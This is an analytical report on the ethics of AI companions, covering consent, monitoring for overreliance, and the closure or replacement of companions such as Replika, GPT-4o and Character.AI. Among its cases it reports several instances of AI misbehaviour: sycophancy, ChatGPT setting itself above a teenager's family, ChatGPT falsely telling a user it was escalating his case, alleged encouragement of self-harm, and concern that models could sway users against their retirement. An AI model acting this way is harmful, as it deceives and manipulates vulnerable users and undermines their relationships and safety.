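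The strongest trial evidence on labels concerns advice rather than attachment. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three permanent banners. The first stated that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this can damage relationships and well-being.

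The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but people felt just as understood and cared for. These labels didn't reliably make people less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. For the strongest label, the 95% confidence interval for how right people felt ran from 0.20 SD lower to 0.02 SD higher, which includes a reduction of 0.15 SD, the size of change the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The trial covered a single short conversation, so it can't show how a reminder affects someone after a year.

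These findings justify moderate confidence that a plain label does little for people who already know they are talking to an AI, and low confidence about whether repeated reminders distress them. But people can know that a system isn't human and still not know whether it has feelings. Some of the users Zhang and Xie interviewed were unsure, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to think AI is conscious. Answering truthfully when someone asks, or correcting someone who seems to believe the system is suffering, gives them information they lack.

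Where the law allows a choice, developers should prefer such answers to timed reminders, which may interrupt a person at a bad moment. They could also test different wordings and timings on consenting adults, measuring distress as well as attachment.

### Asking again as use deepens

Instead of asking users to agree only once, at sign-up, developers could ask again later. Shi, Fang and colleagues propose one notice at sign-up, warning that use may reduce people's preference for human support, and another when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. Bhat proposes a similar approach, "dynamic consent scaffolding", for role-playing apps. Neither proposal has trial results to support it.

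| Condition for consent | Asking once, at sign-up | Asking again later |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Users can't foresee how they will use the system | Users can draw on experience, and the developer can add new findings |
| Understanding | The warning is abstract and easy to forget | The choice is concrete, but frequent notices become something to click past |
| Freedom | Refusing costs little | Refusing may mean losing a confidant, and use may have changed what people want |

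Asking again lets the user decide with better information, but only if the developer chooses the moment well. A notice that appeared when Colin first mentioned his mother's death would have felt like a rebuff. The developer could wait until he next opened the app on an ordinary day, then explain that he seemed to be using the assistant for support as well as for letters. It could ask again after six months, after a year, and whenever it learned something important about the effects.

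Colin also needs more options than accepting everything or losing the assistant. He might keep the conversations but turn off memory for personal subjects, or choose a less intimate tone. If he ignores the question, the developer should leave the service as it is but not add features that deepen the bond. To deal with changed preferences, the developer could ask new users what would worry them later, such as talking to the system every night, and show them their answer if it happens. Colin could still change his mind, but he would be comparing his present view with one he formed before he became attached.

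### Does informed consent settle the matter?

Defenders of consent have their best argument when the effects are deeply uncertain. If experts can't agree on whether Colin's evenings will do him good, the company has no superior knowledge that would justify overruling him. He knows how badly he slept before and how he sleeps now. People accept unpredictable long-term effects whenever they marry or emigrate, and nobody asks them to wait for a trial. A company that withdraws a companion from an adult who has read an honest notice is replacing his guess with its own. Lange's duty of good faith supports the same conclusion.

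Critics answer that consent covers less than this. A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks of a competent operation, but the surgeon must still wash her hands. Consent also goes out of date, because the developer keeps learning from millions of conversations while Colin knows only what the notice told him. The trial by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues raises a practical problem too. If people who read an accurate warning about flattery are still swayed by flattery, the warning shifts responsibility to them without protecting them much. Lange goes further and argues that cultivating reliance remains wrong even with disclosure.

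The two sides are partly talking about different risks. Some uncertainty will remain however careful the developer is, and a competent adult who has real alternatives can accept it. But a developer shouldn't ask Colin to accept a risk that it could remove without making him much worse off. His consent can therefore justify letting him use a warm companion whose long-term effects are unknown, but not training it to flatter him or failing to check whether users are coming to harm.

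### Partners, children and friends

Colin's consent can't cover his sister, who now hears from him half as often. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, suggests that an accommodating AI companion may make the compromises of human relationships seem less worthwhile and may compete with other people for the user's attention. One participant said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes users who compare people with chatbots and find the people disappointing. These accounts come from users and can't show how common the problem is or how the boyfriend felt about it.

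Colin's sister has a reasonable complaint if the developer wins his attention by manipulating him or turning him against her. But she has no right to a fixed number of phone calls from him. If he had joined a choir and called her less, the choir would not have wronged her. She also can't fairly demand a veto over his use of an assistant or access to what he tells it.

Shi, Fang and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. Developers can train systems not to rank themselves above a user's family and friends, and should do so even before the effects of long-term use are known.

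Developers owe more to users' children than to other relatives, because children depend on a parent's attention and can't find another parent. The evidence that AI displaces some human contact comes mainly from adults describing their own lives, so the effect on their children can only be inferred. Still, a developer can make its AI companion easy to pause when a child walks in, and let parents block notifications at mealtimes.

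### Other people's secrets

Suppose Colin's sister told him she was badly in debt, and he mentions it to the assistant. Chiu and Foote draw on a theory of privacy in which someone who hears a secret becomes its co-owner. Colin has shared his sister's secret with a company without asking her.

Requiring consent from everyone a user mentions would make it impossible to talk about grief or family. People discuss their relatives with therapists without asking the relatives' permission, and this is acceptable partly because therapists must keep what they hear confidential. Developers could offer some of the same protection by not building profiles of the people users mention, not using their details for advertising or training, and not letting the system bring up their secrets when someone else may be using the account.

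Limits that apply automatically protect both Colin and the sister better than letting her demand that the company delete what it knows about her. To meet that demand, the company would have to search Colin's conversations, and its answer could reveal that he had been talking about her. Developers can also test for leaks before release. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect personal information when one person's disclosures affect another's privacy.

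### Couples who bring in an AI

Suppose Anna and Marek are quarrelling about money, and each privately asks the same assistant who is right. A system trained to please could agree with both of them, and each would return to the quarrel more certain of being right. Earlier experiments cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to repair a conflict. Since their own trial found that warnings don't reliably undo its influence, the developer has to change the system's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the system offer several perspectives, or ask questions before validating anything. When Anna complains about Marek, the assistant could ask how he would describe the quarrel, and it should not diagnose him or urge her to leave because of a complaint about money.

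This even-handedness has limits. If Anna says that Marek hits her, she needs help to stay safe, and an assistant that asked her to consider his point of view could put her in danger. The experiments treat willingness to make amends as a good outcome, but in her case it would be a bad one.

Some couples may talk to the assistant together. Both partners should agree to the conversation and know what the system will remember. Nothing that one partner has told it privately should appear in a reply the other can read, because a leak could end the relationship or, if the other partner is violent, put the first at risk. The safest default is to start a shared conversation without either person's stored history.

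## Monitoring use and deciding when to intervene

Lange's duty of care requires a developer to look for signs that a user is getting worse, which it can miss even if it writes an honest notice and asks for consent again every six months. The developer has to choose which signs to look for, decide how strong they must be before anyone acts, review doubtful cases, respond, and check whether the response helped.

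### Telling reliance from overreliance

Colin's nightly conversations don't show by themselves that anything is wrong, and nobody knows how much comfort from a machine is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines overreliance without setting a limit on use, as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that makes people less able to decide things for themselves. It lists 14 behaviours, drawn from earlier research, that may be signs of overreliance. It separately lists 35 harms that can come from a relationship with an AI, such as distress, loss of confidence or the AI taking the place of other people.

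They applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding histories that were only storytelling. Three to five people labelled each history, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. The researchers then tested how well language models could find the same behaviours.

| Behaviour of the user | Histories showing it (of 114) | Best detection score (0–1) |
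|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge their feelings or decisions | 13 | 0.93 |
| Takes on emotions from its replies | 9 | 0.91 |
| Gets upset when it falls out of its role | 8 | 0.77 |
| Stays upset after a conflict with it | 6 | 0.78 |
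| Says that it understands or helps as nobody else does | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 4 | 1.00 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Worries that it doesn't care about them | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returns to it compulsively | 1 | 0 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained about 61% of those messages. Twelve histories (10.5%) showed harm, most often a negative emotion such as anger or sadness.

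A developer that treated any single behaviour as a warning sign would flag most companion users, including many who are doing well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for behaviours that recur and combine. Colin was already sharing his private life when he mentioned that he wasn't sleeping. Another user credited her AI partner with keeping her alive, and also told it she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Gratitude alone isn't concerning, but dependence combined with guilt towards a product is a good reason to look more closely.

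The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which overlap with several of the behaviours, so behaviours and harms sometimes occur together only because of how the researchers defined them. The people labelling the histories could see only what users had typed, and a man who has stopped ringing his sister may never mention it. Among the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. The study is therefore much better evidence of what overreliance looks like in a message than of how it develops over months.

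### How well software finds the signs

The detection score in the table, known as F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the software catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Nguyen and colleagues required a score of at least 0.70, along with good performance on messages that didn't show the behaviour. Twelve of the 14 behaviours met this standard with at least one of the models and prompts they tried. The other two, feeling less need for other people and returning compulsively, are among the most worrying. The software never detected them, though there were only six examples to find. The perfect score for feeling less alone is also weak evidence, since it comes from seven examples in four histories.

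These scores would fall in ordinary use. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour to be detected. In the histories, only 87 of 12,726 user messages, about 0.7%, showed someone letting the AI judge their feelings or decisions. If the detector for that behaviour had a precision and recall of 0.93 in the test, it would wrongly flag about 1.75% of messages without it. Among 10,000 messages from the histories, it would find about 63 of the 68 true cases and raise about 174 false alarms, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

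The real figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages in the test difficult. But the software could read up to five messages after the one it was judging, which a system responding live can't do.

### Testing a model's replies

Developers can also test how a model replies to people who may be relying on it too much. OpenAI does this with conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies, and with a written guide to good and bad replies. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over people, for example, the model should respond kindly, encourage contact with others, and perhaps ask what makes talking to people harder.

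OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies on its emotional reliance test rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. Another language model graded the replies. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies in difficult conversations about reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three kinds of conversation they graded, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

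These results are good evidence that OpenAI changed what its model says. They don't show that users became less dependent, because the tests score the model's replies and don't track users over time. For example, every reply Colin gets could score perfectly, and he could still see less of his sister.

Single replies also reveal little about a bond that grows slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is also working on simulated users and on court records from cases of alleged harm. The records may show how a relationship went wrong, but they leave out similar relationships that never led to a lawsuit. Hong Shen, one of the researchers, says the team is still trying to find the right moment to intervene.

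### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has ten million users and 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, are at serious risk. That matches the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
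| Flagged | 13,500 | 99,850 | 113,350 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | 9,885,150 | 9,886,650 |
| Total | 15,000 | 9,985,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 13,500 of the 113,350 flags, or about 12%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of the people who aren't at risk, but there are so many of them that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the people who aren't at risk.

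For every person it flags correctly, the detector flags about 7.4 people by mistake. An automatic response to every flag does more good than harm only if it helps someone at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts someone who isn't. A kind question or a helpline number could easily meet that standard. Locking the account probably wouldn't, because it would take a confidant away from 13,500 people who were in danger and almost 100,000 who weren't, and calling the police would send officers to all of their homes.

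Human review makes a flag more likely to be correct. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and clear 95% of the false ones, the remaining flags cover 12,150 people at risk and about 5,000 who are not, so about 71% are correct. But the reviewers also dismiss 1,350 people who need help. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 18,900 hours, or a full week of work for more than 470 people. Reviewers also have to read the private conversations of almost 100,000 people who were never at serious risk.

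### Matching the response to the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. The table applies this rule to the main options.

| Response | Evidence that it helps | Cost of a false alarm | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a break | Weak; ChatGPT does this, but OpenAI's announcement gives no results | A brief interruption | After unusually long use |
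| Point to other people | Indirect; texting a fellow student reduced loneliness in the UBC trial | Small, but painful for someone who has nobody | When someone relies on the AI alone |
| Change the tone | Moderate for less attachment, weak for better health | The user may feel rejected | Gradually, when dependence recurs |
| Refer to a crisis service | Good evidence that models can learn to do it, less on what users do next | An unwanted message | At any credible sign of danger |
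| Ask a person to review the conversation | It can remove many false alarms | A stranger reads private messages | When a serious response may follow |
| Alert a contact | Plausible but unproven | The contact learns something private | With consent given in advance, after review |
| Lock the account or call the police | Very uncertain | Loss of support, or a frightening visit | Only for grave, imminent danger that a person has confirmed |

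A gentle response can still be tailored to the problem. If Colin keeps asking whether he is right to be angry with his sister, the assistant could ask what he thinks before giving an opinion, or offer several ways of seeing the quarrel. But even good advice can hurt. When a chatbot in Nguyen and colleagues' study encouraged one woman to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. A referral should include free services, and the system should continue the conversation while the user decides.

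Changing the system's tone carries a similar danger. One user complained that her AI partner no longer sent her poems and flowers, and took this as a sign that it cared less. A developer that has encouraged dependence can't fix it by suddenly making the system less affectionate.

Alerting a friend or relative can bring in someone who knows the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name another adult as a contact, who has to accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with no other details from the chat.

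This protects privacy well, but it helps only people who set it up before they need it. NPR had trouble finding the feature (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*), and someone in crisis could have difficulty setting it up. Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, might never have named a contact. Developers could at least offer the feature to everyone on an ordinary day instead of leaving it in the settings.

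Alerts can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI promises to notify parents when teenagers are in danger, but testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and triggered no alert. According to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, one tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. Other testers went on for up to an hour. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts. An unreliable alert may be worse than none if parents trust it and stop checking for themselves.

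### When to involve the police

OpenAI faced a hard decision of this kind in a case that involved violence rather than attachment. In June 2025, its software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, police alleged that the user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

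O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning, which was the standard for a referral at the time. The company has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the account. After the suspect's name became public, it also discovered that she had used a second account, so the ban had made her harder to monitor without keeping her off ChatGPT.

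Setting a threshold from this case alone would be a mistake. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. Without knowing what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too low, too high or about right.

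In 2025 OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That is a reasonable default, because suicidal people who expect the police to come may stop telling anyone how they feel. A developer should still have a way to call emergency services when a reviewer believes someone is dying.

### Surveillance as the price of monitoring

To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a developer has to analyse conversations the user would show to almost nobody. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the developer could keep the results as a lasting profile and use them to increase engagement. The developer could also identify customers who would pay more because they can't bear to leave. Governments may want the records too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

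A developer can learn much of what it needs to know without anyone reading users' chats. Software can label conversations, remove names and report only totals for large groups, which could show, for example, whether signs of dependence rise after an update. These totals are enough to decide whether a product needs to change, but they can't help a particular person who needs help immediately. This method also reduces the loss of privacy without removing it, because software still has to process everyone's messages.

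Reviewers need to read individual chats only in an emergency or to check the detector's accuracy. In an emergency, a reviewer should see only the relevant part of the conversation. Checking the detector requires only a sample. In the example above, reviewers could estimate the share of correct flags to within about two percentage points by reading a random 1,000 of the 113,350 flagged conversations. The developer could ask users in advance for permission to include their chats in the sample.

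Finding the people the detector missed is much harder. There are only 1,500 of them among almost 9.9 million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two on average. A developer that claims to catch 90% of people at risk should explain how it measured that rate. It might use cases reported by families or doctors, or simulated users whose condition it set.

For problems that develop more slowly, Colin could make the choice himself. The developer could offer a monthly check, showing him how his use has changed and asking how often he has seen other people. It could show the results only to him and delete them when he asks. The developer should keep what it learns from safety monitoring separate from advertising, pricing and the features that bring people back, and should delete the data after a short, fixed period.

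### Missing the slow cases

Companies can handle emergencies well and still miss gradual harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or violence. Those limits protect privacy, but the notes would never show that Colin, who might not write a single alarming sentence in five years, had gradually stopped seeing his friends.

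Monitoring also fails when nobody acts on a flag. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral in which the chatbot told him that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025) analysed his transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation inside the company. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Developers should publish how long flagged cases wait for a person to review them, and their systems should never promise a review that won't happen.

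A developer can also mistake the number of warnings it sends for evidence that they work. To find out whether a gentle message helps, it could show the message to a random half of flagged users and, a month later, ask both halves about their loneliness and contact with other people. It should tell everyone in advance that it runs such experiments, and it should never withhold crisis referrals for a test.

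False alarms make such a trial harder. Only 12% of flagged users are at risk, so if the message reduces loneliness by 0.3 SD among them and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is about 0.036 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 12,000 people in each half of the trial. A service with 113,350 flagged users could run it, and could also learn whether the message drives some of them to a less careful rival.

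## Changing or closing a system people are attached to

A developer may have to change or close a companion that some of its users love, either because monitoring shows that it is hurting people or because the company can't afford to keep it running. This has already happened to users of Replika, Soulmate and ChatGPT, and researchers recorded how some of them reacted in the first few weeks. Character.AI's bankruptcy, which began in October 2026, also raises the question of who gets users' conversations.

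### Replika's sudden change

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. The app's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

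De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed at the same time of year in 2022 and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. The season and a general dislike of updates are therefore unlikely explanations. But upset people post more, so the counts exaggerate how many users were upset, and they include subscribers who were angry only about losing a feature they had paid for.

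The researchers' surveys suggest that users feel more than annoyance. In one, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than that with a close friend, but less close than that with a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various things if each ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. However, these were keen users predicting their own feelings, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

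De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to how people judge identity. We recognise someone as the same person largely by their character, so a companion that turns cold can seem to have become someone else, even if it keeps its name and memories. If this is right, even an update that adds features could feel like a loss, and developers can't judge how serious a change is from its technical size. Vidler and Middleweek propose that developers assess users' relationships with a system before changing it.

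### Soulmate's closure and the loss of GPT-4o

Soulmate, another companion app, closed in 2023. According to Scientific American, users realised it was in trouble a few days before they lost access, which gave them a chance to say goodbye. The researcher Jaime Banks got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, and dozens of users contacted her. Many were struggling and expressed deep grief. One man said of his companion, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." The magazine reports no later follow-up, and without a similar group who had no warning, we can't tell whether the goodbyes helped.

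In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and calling its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that in February it would end access through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model.

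The protesters had different complaints. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" over the loss of a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a creative professional who had used GPT-4o as a business partner and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". A company that treats every protester as emotionally dependent will misunderstand many of them. Someone who is grieving may need support, while a professional needs time to rearrange their work.

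In September 2026, Boles reported on Harvard research led by De Freitas that compared the Replika and GPT-5 changes. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "suicide". These words aren't diagnoses, and people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average.

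Replika's users probably had more to lose than OpenAI's, because many had a companion they thought of as a partner. That may explain why the reaction to OpenAI's change was smaller. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Luka gave no warning, but advertising a new model doesn't tell people that the old one is about to disappear.

We can be highly confident that sudden changes distress some attached users, but we have little confidence about how many. For Replika, the earlier analysis found that negative posts rose by 11 points, and the later one found a rise of 25. Both analyses stop within about a month of the change, before Luka restored the old version, so they can't show whether the grief lasts for a year. Neither tracks individual people, so we can't tell whether a user who stopped posting recovered, found another companion or became much worse.

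### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its rescue or sale. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would stay open during the sale but would close if nobody made a suitable bid. Subscriptions would continue, and users could export their data or delete their accounts. The announcement linked to a page of support resources but included no advice about losing a companion or saying goodbye.

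Disney had agreed to open the bidding at $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The bid didn't cover the app or the chats, so it wouldn't have kept any character running on its own.

Users had little influence over the sale. *You can't rent continuity*, a blog essay (EshAlora, 2026), relays a court filing in which the company said that its roughly 163 million past and present users were not creditors and that emailing them all would cost too much. Creditors, the people a company owes money, can take part in a bankruptcy case. The essay also cites a report that exporting chats could take three to four weeks. If an export from Soulmate had taken that long, the app would have closed before it finished.

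On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale of Character.AI must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They set nine conditions for a buyer, including a right for users to delete their data before the sale. They also wanted limits on the commercial use of conversations, according to Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine conditions in the standard contract that the company filed for buyers on 5 November. The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

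The court did order an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Data Sale* (2026). By late November, the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia and formally objected to the sale. It noted that the company held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

An investment fund's new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. It bid $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million including other forms of payment, less than three weeks after the fund set it up, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI told users that the buyer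 would keep the platform running and that their accounts, characters and chat histories would move with it. Character.AI would not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. As of early December, the court had not approved either sale. Judge Shannon had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

If he approves them, adult users will probably keep their companions for now, but only because a bidder wanted to buy the app. The company had told users that the app would otherwise close. The cash price equals about three months of the company's recent losses, so the new owner will have to cut costs or earn more, and either could change the characters.

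The case also shows how continuity can conflict with privacy. A character can't easily continue as the same companion without its old conversations, so current users have a reason to want the buyer to receive those conversations. But the states put monthly users at a little over 20 million, far below 163 million. Most people who ever used Character.AI would therefore have their old chats passed to a stranger and get nothing in return. It would be fairer to transfer the chats of users who agree, give everyone else time to export theirs, and then delete the rest.

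Even deleting the chats wouldn't remove what the company's models learned from them. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) points out that US regulators have made companies destroy models built from improperly collected data, and suggests that the court could apply a similar remedy. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect people whose chats the company had no right to use, but it could also end the companions that other users want to keep. Retraining the models on lawfully collected data would be better for both groups, if the new owner could afford it.

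### When the companion is harmful

A lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to starve and hurt themselves in 2025. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce the behaviour. If a companion that somebody loves does act this way, leaving it unchanged puts that person in danger, but taking it away might too.

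A developer can often remove a companion's dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, without changing its name, memories or sense of humour. Luka made a much broader change than the stated problem required. The Italian regulator was worried about children, but Luka changed adults' companions worldwide, and many users first learned of the change when their companion rejected them. Even if stricter age checks would not have been enough, Luka could at least have explained the change in its own name, outside the chat, and told users that they had done nothing wrong.

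Removing a harmful trait while preserving the companion is harder when people love that trait. If a model agrees with everything its users believe, correcting this will make it seem less loyal to some of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who saw the attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. This may be true of some users, but a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint. Protests are weak evidence of whether a model helps or harms its users, since they may defend it in either case.

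The developer also has to decide how quickly to act. Suppose a companion with 100,000 users causes ten crises a month. Closing it overnight would cause 50 crises, and closing it after a period of preparation would cause 25. Preparation therefore prevents 25 crises, but the companion causes ten more for every month it stays open, so preparation does more good than harm only if it takes less than two and a half months. If the developer can first fix the worst behaviour and cut the rate to two crises a month, the limit rises to twelve and a half months.

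Nobody knows the real rates, and these figures treat every crisis as equally serious, but they show how fixing the worst replies first gives a developer more time to help people prepare. If the developer can't fix replies that put people in immediate danger, it should close the companion at once and focus on supporting the people who lose it.

### Do developers owe continuity?

Some users want a developer to keep their companion as it is for as long as they need it. The argument for such a duty runs roughly as follows:

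1. A developer that invites people to rely on a companion is partly responsible for their reliance.
2. Losing the companion can leave them worse off than if it had never existed.
3. Only the developer can keep it running.
4. So the developer must keep it running for as long as people rely on it.

The premises are often true, but they don't support so strong a conclusion. One problem is cost, because an old model needs servers and staff even when few people use it. A model that costs $50,000 a month to run costs $5 per user when 10,000 people use it and $500 per user when only 100 remain. At that point, the company could probably do more good by spending the money on helping them move. Safety is another problem, since a company required to preserve a companion exactly as it was would also have to preserve its faults.

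People must also be free to close a business. Clinicians' rules let a therapist end treatment after preparing the client, and nobody expects her to keep practising until her last client no longer needs her. Similarly, a company's staff may want to leave, and its investors may refuse to fund more losses. A bankrupt company can't keep a promise of endless service. A legal duty to provide it might also discourage careful developers from serving isolated people, who are the most likely to rely on a companion for years.

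These objections show that a developer has no duty to run a companion forever, but it still has a duty to end the service well. It can give people advance notice, an explanation and a copy of their conversations. It owes more if it has promised more. De Freitas and colleagues list a lifetime subscription to Replika at $299.99, and someone who buys one can reasonably expect either many years of service or some money back. A company shouldn't sell lifetime subscriptions if it can't afford to honor them.

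EshAlora argues that people can be sure of keeping a companion only if they run it on their own computer. This protects them from a company's bankruptcy or change of mind, but it takes equipment and technical skill. If the companion began to encourage self-harm, nobody else could correct it. A developer that released a model trained on private chats might also expose its users' secrets. Some adults may reasonably choose this option, but it doesn't relieve developers of their duties to everyone else.

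### How to end or replace a companion

Developers should write a closure plan before anyone becomes attached, because a company will find it hard to write one when it is running out of money. The same steps apply to replacing a model, although a small repair doesn't need all of them. In the table, "indirect evidence" means that studies of users' reactions to past changes suggest a step would help but didn't test it.

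| Step | What the developer does | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells users at least 60 days ahead, unless waiting would be dangerous | Indirect evidence: people protested at losing GPT-4o without notice, but Soulmate's users grieved despite a few days' warning |
| Reasons | Explains the change truthfully and in its own name | Argument from honesty; Replika's users were left guessing |
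| Transition | Runs the old and new versions side by side so that people can move when they are ready | Argument alone |
| Export | Provides chats, memories and character settings in a form that other products can use | Argument alone: people should be able to keep their own words |
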